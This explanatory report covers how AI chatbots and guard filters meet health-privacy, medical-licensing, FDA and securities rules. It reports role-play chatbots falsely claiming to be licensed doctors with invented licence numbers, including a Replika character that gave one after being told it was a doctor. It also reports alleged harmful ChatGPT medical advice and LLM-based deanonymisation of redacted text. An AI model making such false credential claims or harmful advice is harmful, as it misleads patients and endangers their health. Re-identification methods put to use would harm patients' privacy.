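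Combining methods raises recall further. Burkin's most cautious combination missed only 10 of 889 identifiers in a second set of nursing notes, a recall of 98.9%, although just 54% of its redactions were correct. A version without the named-entity model had 96.5% recall and 83% precision. Despite its low precision, the cautious version removed only 0.57% of the ordinary text, because the notes contained less than one identifier each on average.

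When Burkin had a guard model review the identifiers it had found and discard any mistakes, recall fell to 71% because the model also discarded many real identifiers.

A filter's name and purpose are a poor guide to its performance on medical text, so a hospital has to test the filter on its own notes. Burkin ran OpenAI's Privacy Filter with its default settings, and it found 33% of the identifiers in the nursing notes and 29% in a set of discharge summaries, but 70% in short synthetic search queries.

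Even a local test can mislead if most of the identifiers are easy to find or unimportant. In the Oxford records, 6,870 of the 6,901 names belonged to health care staff, so a filter could miss all 31 patient names and still find 99.6% of the names. In the Texas notes, 72% of the identifiers were dates.

Annotators can also miss identifiers when they label the test notes. In Texas, the language models removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, such as codes for operating rooms and abbreviations for the hospital. An expert examined 49 of these and judged them all to be PHI. Palacios and colleagues then corrected the labels in the ten notes with the largest disagreements. Sonnet's recall on those notes fell from 97% to 85% when measured against the corrected labels. Instructions that named the hospital's abbreviations and buildings raised recall to 98%, though the researchers had developed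 those instructions using the same collection of notes.

### From single identifiers to whole notes

These recall figures refer to single identifiers, but under Safe Harbor one that slips through is enough to leave a note identifiable. If a filter has recall r, a note contains n identifiers, and errors are independent, then

probability that the note comes through clean = rⁿ

At 99% recall, a filter misses at least one identifier in about 18% of notes that contain 20 of them (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.182).

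| Identifiers in the note | 95% recall | 99% recall | 99.9% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 55 | 6% | 58% | 95% |

The Texas notes that contained identifiers had about 55 each. A filter would need a recall of about 99.95% to remove every identifier from 99% of notes containing 20 each, well above any figure in the three studies for real clinical notes. A chatbot's reply is usually shorter. With two identifiers per reply and 99% recall, 98% of replies would have every identifier removed, but a hospital that sent 10,000 such replies would still leak identifiers in about 200.

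Errors are rarely independent. A filter that fails to recognise an unusual surname may miss it every time it occurs in a note. Misses then cluster in fewer notes, so more notes have no misses than the formula predicts, but the others leak more identifiers. The average number of misses per note doesn't depend on whether errors are independent. Burkin's most cautious combination missed 1,371 of 29,023 identifiers in 494 discharge summaries, or 2.8 per summary. Most of the difficulty of those identifiers comes from generated names, so real summaries might give a different figure.

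*ClinFly*, a tool for medical reports in languages other than English, removed 443 of 449 identifiers from 50 reports on real patients, a recall of 99%. The six misses were in at most six reports, so at least 88% of the reports had every identifier removed. Three of the misses were place names such as "Paris", which only slightly narrow the search for a patient. The other three were the maiden name of a patient's mother, which could directly identify the family.

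### Identifying people from redacted text

A note can omit all the identifiers on the 18-item list and still contain clues to the patient's identity. *Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 222,949 notes from a New York hospital, redacted with a rule-based program called Philter. The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict six facts about each patient or note, including sex, borough and type of insurance. The model identified patients' sex with over 99.7% accuracy. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, its predictions of borough scored 78 on the redacted notes, 83 on the originals, and 59 when it received only the diagnosis.

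Jiang and colleagues then calculated how often an attacker could pick out the right patient by matching these predictions against the hospital's full patient list. The highest chance was 0.34%, or about 1 in 300, which is 37 times the chance for someone who guessed the most common value of each fact. Few attackers would have the full list, but some would know other things about the patient.

Philter found only 91% of identifiers in Burkin's nursing notes, so some of BERT's success may have come from place names and dates left in the text rather than from clues in the medical content. The diagnosis-only result avoids this problem but is much weaker.

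Newer models can search the web for a person who fits a description. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used widely available models with web search on 24 anonymised interviews with scientists, taken from a public dataset. The models linked six interviews to specific published works, which in some cases identified the scientist.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) presents a larger test built from 822 synthetic interviews based on public information about real people. The best systems named the right person in about 48% of the interviews. Removing names, places and organisations from a sample of interviews whose subjects the models could identify still left 85.3% identifiable by at least one model.

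Neither of these studies used medical records. Their subjects had public work or web pages for a model to find, while most patients have published nothing about their illnesses. The results are most worrying for patients whose notes mention a distinctive job, an unusual accident or an event in the news. Jiang and colleagues' experiment is the closest to an attack on real patients, but its result is a calculated probability that depends on a generous assumption about the attacker.

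Clues to a patient's identity can also build up over a conversation. In *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* (Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), simulated doctors described synthetic patients to a chatbot one fact at a time, starting with details such as age by decade and gender and moving on to diagnosis and medication. None of these facts is on the Safe Harbor list, so a redaction filter would pass every message. After each fact, the researchers counted how many of 133,262 synthetic patients matched everything disclosed so far. By the end, 79.9% of the patients were in a matching group of fewer than five, which typically took seven facts. An attacker would still need the conversation and a database that links those facts to names, and the groups would be larger in a larger population.

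Such findings don't automatically rule out Safe Harbor. According to HHS, knowing of studies on re-identification does not by itself give an organisation actual knowledge that a recipient could identify its patients. The organisation does have that knowledge if someone tells it that the recipient has an algorithm that can do this, unless it later learns otherwise. Expert determination is better suited to changing technology because the expert has to consider what the recipient could find out. Organisations can also restrict where the text goes. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, a review, describes how UK bodies keep redacted records in secure data environments, which limit who can use the data and how.

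### Duties outside the text

LiteLLM's *[Beta] Guardrail Policies* explains how to group checks and assign them to teams in a program that routes requests to language models. In one example configuration, a policy named "hipaa-compliance" applies to requests tagged "healthcare". A test on the page lists only one check that would run on such a request, "pii_masking". Another example defines a check of that name, which applies the open-source redaction tool Presidio to the request before the model receives it. Customers name their own policies, and the page does not describe this one as satisfying HIPAA. A hospital that copied the example would still have several other duties to meet.

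An output filter acts too late to keep protected health information in the prompt from the company that runs the model. Masking the prompt before sending it can help, but the result depends heavily on the settings. When Burkin ran Presidio with a clinical named-entity model and every built-in recogniser switched on, precision was 4.9%. Switching off three of the recognisers raised precision to 55% and lowered recall by two percentage points. Masking can also remove details that the model needs, such as the dates that show how long a patient has taken a drug.

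A vendor that handles PHI for a hospital needs a business associate agreement with it. HHS notes that the vendor may remove identifiers for the hospital only if the agreement authorises this. A hospital that sends notes to an outside guard model for redaction is already sharing PHI, so it needs the agreement before it sends any. Palacios and colleagues used Amazon's cloud under an agreement that barred Amazon from keeping the prompts and outputs or training on them. Burkin ran the models on a single workstation, so the text never left it. Weatherhead and colleagues point out that doctors who paste case details into a consumer chatbot often have no such agreement.

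HIPAA's Security Rule requires controls on who can use systems that hold electronic PHI, and a way to record and examine activity in those systems. A filter's log covers only a small part of that activity. If the log quotes the text that the filter removed, the log itself contains PHI and needs the same protection as the medical record. For this reason, Burkin's detectors report only the position and category of each identifier.

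If PHI reaches the wrong person, the hospital must generally notify the affected patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. The filter doesn't flag the identifiers it misses, so it can't help the hospital discover them. LiteLLM can report which checks ran on a request, but the hospital also needs staff to look for leaks, investigate complaints and decide whether an incident requires notice.

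Redaction can also obstruct patients' right to copies of their own records, which include the identifiers. Suppose Ana asks the hospital's chatbot for her blood sugar results over the past year. HHS counts the dates of laboratory tests as identifiers under Safe Harbor, so a filter that masks every listed identifier would give her the results without their dates. The hospital could turn off the masking when a patient is logged in to her own record, but it would then depend on the login system to confirm that the reader is Ana.

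## Medical advice and therapy: licensing laws and the medical device line

Besides HIPAA, which controls where a patient's information may go, other health laws control who may diagnose and treat patients and what software may do in a clinician's place. In the United States, state boards license doctors and can act against people who practise medicine without a licence, as Health Law Advisor's *Emilie Is Not a Psychiatrist* explains. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software.

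Whether a chatbot complies with a ban on falsely claiming a health licence depends almost entirely on what it writes. Software cannot hold a medical licence, so a filter can treat "I am a licensed psychiatrist" as false whenever a chatbot writes it about itself, without checking a register.

### Bans on claiming a health licence

California law already barred people from using certain titles, letters and phrases to suggest falsely that they held a health care licence. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) applies those bans to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses the same terms in its "advertising or functionality". It also prohibits terms that indicate or imply that the "care, advice, reports, or assessments" offered through the AI come from a human with the appropriate licence. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, and the board that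 licenses the profession can ask a court to stop it. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory*.

Pennsylvania is relying on an older law that does not mention AI. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on May 1, accuses the company behind Character.AI of practising medicine unlawfully. Character.AI lets people create characters and chat with those made by others. According to the complaint, a state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The character mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment.

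When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed to have attended medical school in London, practised for seven years and registered in Britain. It also claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave a licence number that the state says is not valid. By mid-April, users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

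Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act bars anyone except a medical doctor from practising medicine, purporting to practise it, or "hold[ing] forth as authorized to practice medicine and surgery", through a title or otherwise. The state does not have to prove that anyone was injured. Its case rests mainly on the title and the false licence number, both of which a filter could have found in the text.

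The state is also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply before the case is decided, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*. Character.AI responded in a statement that users should treat whatever a character says as fiction, and that it warns them not to rely on characters for professional advice (Michigan Public, 2026). The case appears to be pending.

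Other services have the same problem. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes a test by the news organisation Spotlight PA. A reporter selected or created doctor characters on ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots, listed invented symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when prompted. "Dr. Jenna" on Talkie gave the number 12345. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same circumstances. White does not report how many conversations the reporter had, so the test shows that the false claims were easy to obtain but not how often ordinary users see them.

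Kindroid told Spotlight PA that its model invents a licence number to match the role, just as it would invent a patient's history, and that it cannot look anything up in the state's register. The reporter's experience with Replika fits this explanation. A Replika character at first declined to give medical advice and suggested seeing a health care provider, but after the reporter told it that it was a doctor, it supplied a licence number on request.

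### A filter for licence claims

A pattern matcher would be poor at finding these claims, because invented license numbers need not follow any state's format and many false claims contain no number at all. Emilie's number was PS306189 and Dr. Jenna's was 12345. A therapy chatbot that 404 Media tested on Meta's AI Studio gave LP94372 and offered to explain how to verify it.

A guard model could instead read the reply, the user's last message and the character's description, and decide whether the reply claims or implies that the chatbot is a licensed health worker. It must still allow sentences such as "Ask a licensed psychiatrist" and "Dr. Lee is licensed in Florida." If the guard model finds a violation, the filter could replace the reply with a statement that the user is talking to software that has no licence.

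Even a very good filter would miss some false claims on a large service. Suppose 1% of Emilie's 45,500 interactions, or 455, had included a false claim. A filter with 99% recall would have missed about five of those claims, and in California each of the five would be a separate violation. Emilie is one of more than 18 million characters on the service, according to the Pennsylvania complaint.

Fiction is harder to handle. In a short story written for a user, a psychiatrist may recite her licence number without misleading anyone. In a role-play, the chatbot may write the same line in the first person to someone who has just described their own symptoms. California's law has no exception for fiction, and the Pennsylvania court has not yet decided how much Character.AI's warnings matter. A filter could look for signs that the user is seeking real help, but someone playing a patient may write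 exactly what a real patient would.

A cautious company could let characters play doctors but make them drop the role whenever a user asks about credentials or treatment. This would spoil some role-play. The filter would also have to process the earlier conversation as well as each new reply. For example, the Replika character's reply "Let's focus on getting you feeling better, shall we?" contains no title and is misleading only because of what came before it.

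Some implied claims appear outside the replies, in a character's name ("Dr. Jenna") or description ("Doctor of psychiatry", in Emilie's case). A filter that checks only replies would miss both, yet California's law covers advertising as well as the way the product works, so the company also has to check names, profiles and advertisements. Users may have written them. The law firm Dechert notes, for example, that a user created Emilie.

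In a hospital, the same claim may be true. Suppose an assistant drafts a letter to Ana Ruiz that begins, "As your cardiologist, I recommend a lower dose." If her cardiologist reads, corrects and signs it, the opening is accurate. If the software sends it without a doctor's review, Ana will wrongly believe that a doctor has considered her case. A filter can distinguish the two only if it has a record of who approved the letter. California's ban on implying that a licensed human is providing the advice does not contain the word "falsely", and the law does not specify how the ban applies to a draft that a doctor adopts.

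According to the California legislature's summary of existing law, clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical information must also include, with certain exemptions, a notice that AI generated the message and instructions for reaching a human. A filter can add both, but a person still has to be available to respond to patients.

A filter that removes every title and licence number would not stop a chatbot from diagnosing people. The Pennsylvania law forbids practising medicine as well as claiming to be a doctor, so a company using such a filter could still face a case about the advice itself.

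### State laws on AI therapy

Several states have passed laws about what AI may do in mental health care. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as of November 10. The Illinois and Nevada statutes impose several kinds of duty and permit some uses of AI, so "ban" is a simplification.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* requires that a licensed professional conduct any therapy offered to the public, and limits how that professional may use AI. Violations can cost up to $10,000 each. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) has separate rules for companies that provide AI systems, for mental health professionals and for public schools. Companies face penalties of up to $15,000 per violation. The main clauses can be sorted as follows:

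| Kind of duty | Illinois | Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Do not advertise therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | Do not state or imply that an AI system is a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor, or that it can provide professional mental health care |
| Context | Do not let AI conduct "therapeutic communication" with clients | Do not offer a system "specifically programmed" to do what would be professional care if a person did it |
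| Process | Get written consent before using AI for support work on recorded or transcribed sessions; review and approve AI-written treatment plans | Check the accuracy of reports and session notes that AI has generated or organised |
| Accountability | The licensed professional takes full responsibility for the AI's interactions and outputs | A professional who breaks the rules faces discipline from the licensing board |

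Nevada's ban on claims is the easiest of these to turn into a filter. It lists several of the forbidden titles and covers an "avatar or embodiment" of the system, so it seems to apply to characters like Emilie. But a chatbot's claim breaks the rule only if the company "knowingly" caused or programmed the chatbot to make it. A filter cannot establish what the company knew, but its log might help someone else do so, for example by showing that the filter had flagged the same character hundreds of times and nobody had acted.

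Nevada's other rule for companies concerns how they design a system. If a company programs a chatbot to deliver a course of treatment for depression, deleting the word "therapist" from every reply does not change what the company has built. A general-purpose assistant that sometimes discusses depression may fall outside the rule, even if some of its replies are identical to that chatbot's. An investigator would distinguish the two by looking at the developer's instructions to the model and the product's purpose.

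Illinois defines therapeutic communication as an interaction in a clinical or professional setting that aims to diagnose, treat or address someone's mental, emotional or behavioural health concerns. Its examples include treatment strategies, feedback on behaviour and "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy in response to psychological or emotional distress". Unlike a claim to hold a licence, which asserts a particular fact, empathy can appear in almost any polite reply.

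Which rule applies to a message depends on the operator, the setting and the purpose, so a filter would need information about all three. For example, a psychologist's chatbot might send this to a client between sessions: "That sounds frightening. Try writing down what you were thinking just before the panic started." This is probably therapeutic communication, which Illinois does not let the psychologist delegate to AI. The Act does not apply if the same words appear in a public self-help guide that does not purport to offer therapy. It also exempts religious counselling and peer support, defining the latter as help from people with experience of mental illness or addiction.

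Even a receptionist's chatbot could be hard to filter. Illinois allows AI to help with scheduling and to draft messages about practical arrangements, as long as they include no therapeutic advice. A client might write, "I can't stop crying. Can I come in sooner?" and the chatbot might reply, "I'm so sorry you're going through this. We can see you at three." A filter that applied the law's definition literally would delete the first sentence of the reply because it expresses empathy to someone in distress.

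One clause of the Act may restrict the filter itself, because it bars licensed professionals in Illinois from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states". Read literally, that could cover a guard model that scans clients' messages for signs of suicidal thinking so that a therapist can step in. The Act has no exception for safety filters, although a regulator or court might read the clause more narrowly.

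### What a professional's review adds

Illinois lets AI write treatment recommendations and plans if a licensed professional reviews and approves them. Unlike a text filter, a psychologist who knows the client may remember that an exercise made an earlier panic attack worse, or notice that the plan omits a problem the client mentioned only in person. The psychologist can also question the client before deciding. The professional takes full responsibility for the output, so the client and the state can hold someone accountable.

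Review by a professional does not make every use of AI lawful. Illinois's ban on direct therapeutic communication by AI has no exception for supervised systems, so a psychologist cannot make a live therapy chatbot lawful by reading its transcripts. Nevada is stricter in some respects, because mental health professionals there may not use AI in providing care directly to a patient. They may use it for administrative tasks such as scheduling, billing and organising session notes, but must independently check the accuracy of those notes.

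Software can help enforce review. A clinic could use it to hold every AI-written treatment plan until a professional approves it, and to record who approved it and when. The software cannot ensure that the professional read the plan carefully. If someone approves 40 plans in ten minutes, a supervisor will have to notice this from the recorded times.

### When software becomes a medical device

A licensed clinician's review also matters under federal device law, because FDA considers what a company intends its software to do and for whom, whereas state licensing boards mostly consider who is practising a profession. If the software is a device, the company may need FDA's clearance or approval before selling it.

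The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some clinical decision support software, which helps with medical decisions, from the definition of a device. FDA first issued final guidance on these exclusions in 2022, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts. The version now in force, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from January 29, 2026. The guidance is not binding, but the four statutory criteria it interprets are. To escape the definition by this route, a software function must meet all of them:

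1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or sensor, or a pattern of such signals.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms, a laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

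FDA reads the third criterion to exclude software that replaces or directs a professional's judgment. Software can meet this criterion if it lists treatment options, but not if it gives a specific treatment directive. When only one option is clinically appropriate, FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements against software that recommends it, as long as the software meets the other criteria.

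Suppose a hospital's assistant reads Ana's latest laboratory results and lists drugs that her doctor could add to her metformin, along with the guideline it used. The classification could change even if the list did not:

| Version of the assistant | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| The doctor receives the list and can review its basis | Not a device |
| Ana receives the list instead | Device: fails criterion 3 |
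| The list draws on readings from a continuous glucose monitor | Device: fails criteria 1 and 2 |
| The doctor cannot find out how the software chose the drugs | Device: fails criterion 4 |
| The assistant also sounds an alarm for a life-threatening emergency | Device for that function: fails criteria 3 and 4 |

Under the guidance, a single blood sugar result is medical information, whereas repeated readings from a continuous monitor form a pattern. The software might output the same three drug names in both cases. A filter that checks only those names could not determine which data the software had used or who would read the output.

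For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its documentation identify the intended users and patients, describe the necessary inputs, and explain in plain language how the developer built and tested the method. The software should also show relevant facts and any missing data for each patient. A filter could require every recommendation to name a dated guideline and list missing test results. But it could not check from the reply whether the guideline supports the recommendation, or whether the developer tested the method on patients like Ana.

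FDA also considers urgency, because a doctor in an emergency may not have time to examine the software's reasons. It is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which may lead a doctor to follow bad advice or fail to act because no alert appeared. For this reason, an alert for suspected stroke or sepsis is a device function even when a doctor receives it. In another of FDA's examples, software that uses blood pressure, smoking history and other factors to predict future heart trouble may avoid enforcement, but similar software that predicts an event within 24 hours remains a focus of FDA oversight.

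### Whether a disclaimer or gentler wording changes the result

Companies often tell users that a chatbot does not give medical advice. In the hypothetical case of Ana's drug list, that disclaimer would not make her a health care professional or train her to assess the recommendation, so the software would still fail the third criterion. Under the four criteria, a disclaimer cannot substitute for a health care professional as the user or for a basis that the user can review.

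What the company writes elsewhere can still matter. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* advises that intended use and marketing continue to drive the risk of device regulation. A disclaimer may help describe the intended use of a general reference tool, but it is less persuasive if the company's advertisement promises that the tool will diagnose a rash.

Two FDA examples come close to directly testing whether gentler wording changes how software is classified. Both involve software that analyses five consecutive intervals between heartbeats from a portable heart monitor. One version diagnoses atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, while the other identifies a possible irregularity and recommends follow-up testing. FDA classifies both as devices because both analyse a pattern of signals. A filter that replaced "you have atrial fibrillation" with "you may want further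 tests" would not have changed the classification.

If software for doctors sometimes writes "Start insulin tonight", a filter could replace the instruction with a list of options and reasons, which is closer to what the test's third criterion allows. But the law classifies a software function by its intended purpose rather than classifying each reply separately. If the company designed the product to direct treatment, a filter that rewords occasional instructions would be weak evidence of a different purpose.

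Failing these criteria does not make software illegal or mean that FDA will act against it. FDA has other policies for software used by patients, including one for low-risk wellness products, and it does not enforce every device requirement against every product. A company that offers patients a chatbot therefore has to examine those policies and cannot rely on its filter's test scores alone.

### Lawsuits over ChatGPT's medical advice

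The 2026 suits against OpenAI concern the advice itself more than false titles. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that the plaintiff accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence and failing to protect people who seek health advice. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, which appears to cover the same case, reports a pastor's allegation that inaccurate advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (a blocked lung artery).

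The parents of a woman with epilepsy filed another suit in California after her death. They allege that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine when it designed a schedule for reducing her seizure medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. In October, CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice* covered a suit by David Rosenthal, from Washington. He alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, gave him dosing instructions and reassured him when he went against his doctor. He also alleges that he was in hospital with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it.

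In these recent cases, the plaintiffs have yet to prove what ChatGPT wrote, that it caused their injuries, or that giving such advice counts as practising medicine. The cases still illustrate different problems for a filter. A filter that blocked only claims to be a licensed professional would pass a schedule for reducing a drug if the reply made no such claim. A stricter filter could block any schedule with doses and dates, but it would also block replies to a nurse who wanted the schedule in the drug's official labelling, or to a patient who had lost a doctor's written instructions and pasted in a photograph of them.

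The danger of such a schedule depends on the patient's condition, other drugs and past seizures, and on whether a doctor is monitoring the change. A guard model that reads the whole conversation may detect some of these facts, such as that the patient has epilepsy and has not mentioned a doctor. It cannot examine the patient or confirm that what they wrote is complete.

Harm from delayed care is different because it may result from what a reply leaves out. If someone reports chest pain and sudden breathlessness, a filter could require the reply to recommend emergency care. Like any rule that requires text, this works only if the filter recognises the situation. A user may mention the chest pain on Monday and the breathlessness on Thursday, so a filter that reads one exchange at a time could miss the combination. It could also miss repeated reassurance, where each reply looks harmless but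 the whole conversation persuades someone not to see a doctor.

### The cost of blocking health information

A company could reduce its legal exposure by refusing to discuss symptoms, drugs or mental health, but it would block many lawful and useful replies. Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* similarly argues that Nevada's law could deny residents a safe and effective new form of treatment. This objection is strongest where the alternative is no treatment. It also assumes that the AI treatment works, which would have to be shown for each product. The FDA treats software that gives patients recommendations as a device, but says it supports wider access to safe and effective decision support for patients.

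Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, co-wrote a study in which doctors judged the diagnoses of common language models accurate about 76% of the time. She told Spotlight PA, as White reports, that the error rate was more than double that of an average physician. She also doubted that disclaimers get through to users, and worried about people who lack the training to recognise a wrong answer. Someone who can see a doctor promptly would do better to see one. But people also use chatbots as they use search engines, and the comparison with a doctor is less relevant for someone who would otherwise search the web or wait.

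Broad filters also have low precision when violations are rare. If 1% of health replies were unlicensed practice, a filter that caught 95% of them and flagged 10% of lawful replies would block about ten lawful replies for each violation it caught. These figures are hypothetical, but a filter triggered by drug names or the word "depression" could easily flag more than 10% of lawful replies.

Both state therapy laws allow self-help material that does not claim to offer therapy, so a filter that blocks every discussion of anxiety would go further than either law requires. A narrower policy could let the chatbot explain what a drug does and list its common side effects, but have it refer users who ask about changing their own dose to a pharmacist or doctor. This policy would still produce mistakes, and the referral would help only if the user could reach someone in time.

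Some proposed rules would require chatbots to add messages to a conversation rather than remove information. In March 2026, Pennsylvania's Senate passed a bill that would require chatbots to remind users frequently that they are not talking to a person and to refer anyone who mentions self-harm to a crisis service. The state House had not voted on it when White reported in June. Software could count the turns since the last reminder and insert a crisis number, but it would have to recognise indirect mentions of self-harm. A crisis referral can accompany a useful answer, whereas a fixed refusal might leave someone with urgent symptoms unaware that they need care.

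## US securities rules on communications with customers

US securities law has detailed rules on the wording of brokerage firms' messages to customers and on the people who review them, because firms had to check what their staff wrote long before chatbots existed. The same rules apply when software writes the message. A quarter of FINRA's member firms have told it that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026).

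Besides FINRA's Rule 2210 on communications and Regulation Best Interest from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), two more rules matter here. FINRA's Rule 3110 covers supervision, and the SEC's marketing rule applies to investment advisers, firms that charge for advice and register separately from brokers. The main duties can be sorted by what someone would need in order to check them:

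| Duty | Rule | Kind of duty | Needed besides the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not promise or predict returns | 2210 | Output | Usually nothing |
| Treat risks and benefits fairly, and omit no material fact | 2210 | Output and context | Facts about the product |
| Make no factual claim without support | Marketing rule | Context | The adviser's evidence |
| Recommend only what is in the customer's best interest | Best Interest | Context | The customer's file and the alternatives |
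| Do not recommend an excessive series of trades | Best Interest | Aggregate | The account's history |
| Have a principal approve certain retail communications | 2210 | Process and accountability | The approval record |
| File certain communications with FINRA | 2210 | Process | The filing record |
| Review correspondence under written procedures | 3110 | Process and accountability | The procedures and review records |
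| Keep copies | 2210 and SEC rules | Process | The archive |

### Promises of returns

FINRA bans "promissory" statements and, with a few exceptions, any prediction of performance. A guard model can enforce most of this by checking only the chatbot's reply. For example, telling a customer "This fund will earn you 8% a year" breaks the rule regardless of who the customer is or how good the fund is.

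A guard model that checks the whole reply can usually distinguish prohibited claims from permitted ones, and a keyword list would do worse. For example, "No one can guarantee you 8% a year" contains suspicious words but is sound advice, and "This Treasury note pays 4% a year until 2031" lawfully describes a fixed rate of interest. The rule also allows hypothetical illustrations of mathematical principles, so a chatbot may explain that $10,000 growing at 6% a year becomes about $17,900 in ten years. If it adds that a particular fund should do the same, the illustration becomes a projection.

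Several other parts of Rule 2210 are just as specific. A firm may not call income tax-free if the customer will owe the tax later. An illustration comparing taxable with tax-deferred growth may not assume a return above 10% a year. A firm that mentions FINRA's review of a communication may use only the words "Reviewed by FINRA" or "FINRA Reviewed". Software can check all three, but it needs some product data to check the first. Testimonials about a firm's advice or performance must warn that other customers' experience may differ and that past success does not guarantee future success. If the firm paid more than $100 for the testimonial, it must disclose the payment, so a filter would need the payment records.

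The amendment due in February 2027, which the SEC approved in October 2026, will make the ban on projections harder to automate. *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026) describes the amendment's three conditions. The firm must have written procedures to ensure that the communication is relevant to the likely finances and goals of its intended audience. It must explain the assumptions behind the projection, along with the risks and limitations. It must also keep records of where the projection came from.

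A filter could look for assumptions and risks in the text, but the other two conditions concern the firm's procedures and records. An earlier draft would have required firms to disclose whether the figures are net of fees and why actual results might differ. Those disclosures would have been easier to check, but FINRA dropped them, along with an express requirement that projections have a reasonable basis. State securities regulators had asked for stronger safeguards, including procedures to ensure that retail investors who receive projections have the expertise and resources to understand them, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Broker/Dealer Firms Receive Green Light on Projecting Investment Performance, Targeted Returns*.

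The SEC's marketing rule lets investment advisers present hypothetical performance with restrictions (Sidley, *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update*, 2026). In 2024 the SEC fined five advisory firms for advertising hypothetical performance without adopting the required policies on who should see it, a violation that a filter checking only the advertisements' wording would not have caught.

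For a chatbot open to the general public, the simplest policy is to keep blocking projections after February. The exception permits projections but doesn't require them, and FINRA has said that the exception generally won't cover messages to a mass retail audience. A firm with wealthy or institutional clients would lose more by blocking projections. It could instead give the filter each customer's category and allow projections only for customers its procedures cover.

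### Balance and omission

A reply can break Rule 2210 even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a customer asks about a private credit fund, which lends to companies outside the banking system, and the chatbot answers, "The fund pays 9% a year in monthly distributions and lends to more than 200 businesses." The customer may not realise that the fund limits withdrawals. Almazora reports that in the second quarter of 2026, investors in Blackstone's private credit fund asked to redeem about 10% of its shares, roughly twice what such funds typically allow.

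A guard model could detect that this reply mentions benefits but no risks, but it would need information about the fund to identify which risk is missing. A firm could supply a fact sheet for each product and instruct the guard model to check that any reply promoting the fund mentions the withdrawal limit, the charges and the risk of default. This would turn part of the duty into a requirement to include particular text. The filter would then depend on whoever writes the fact sheet to choose the right facts and keep them current, since a fair reply could become misleading when the facts change. FINRA suggests, for example, that firms update their marketing materials for private credit when an issuer's finances get worse.

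FINRA allows information in a footnote only if its placement doesn't hinder the investor's understanding, so adding "All investments involve risk" to every reply would not solve the problem. A customer who reads three enthusiastic paragraphs about income followed by that warning may still not know that the money could be hard to withdraw.

Comparisons are somewhat easier to check because the rule lists what to consider. A retail communication that compares two investments must disclose all material differences between them, including, where relevant, objectives, costs, liquidity, safety, guarantees, price fluctuation and tax. If a chatbot compares a savings account with a bond fund, a guard model can use that list to flag a reply that discusses only the yield. It may still miss a difference that isn't on the list.

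Firms must also give explanations appropriate to the audience. A first-time investor would need an explanation of a bond's duration, the usual measure of how far its price moves when interest rates change, but a pension fund's investment staff may not. Messages sent only to institutions also follow different approval rules, unless the firm has reason to believe that the recipient will forward them to retail investors. According to FINRA's answers to common questions, the ability to forward an email is not enough by itself. If the firm learns that an institution is forwarding its messages, it must treat future messages to that institution as retail communications until it reasonably concludes that the forwarding has stopped. A filter would need an up-to-date list of institutions known to forward messages this way.

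### The customer's file and the firm's incentives

Regulation Best Interest applies only to recommendations, so a filter must first detect them. "Buy this fund" is easy to detect. "Most people in your position move their old workplace pension into an account with us" is harder because it names no security, but it may still be an account recommendation, which the regulation also covers. A filter that searches for the names of stocks and funds would miss it.

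A filter that detects recommendations could catch some bad ones if it had access to the customer's file. If the file shows that a customer will need her savings for a house in six months, a guard model can flag a reply recommending a fund that restricts withdrawals. Less obvious problems are harder to catch. The customer may own investments elsewhere that she never mentioned. Two funds may both fit her goals while one costs much more, and the reply won't show that a cheaper one was available.

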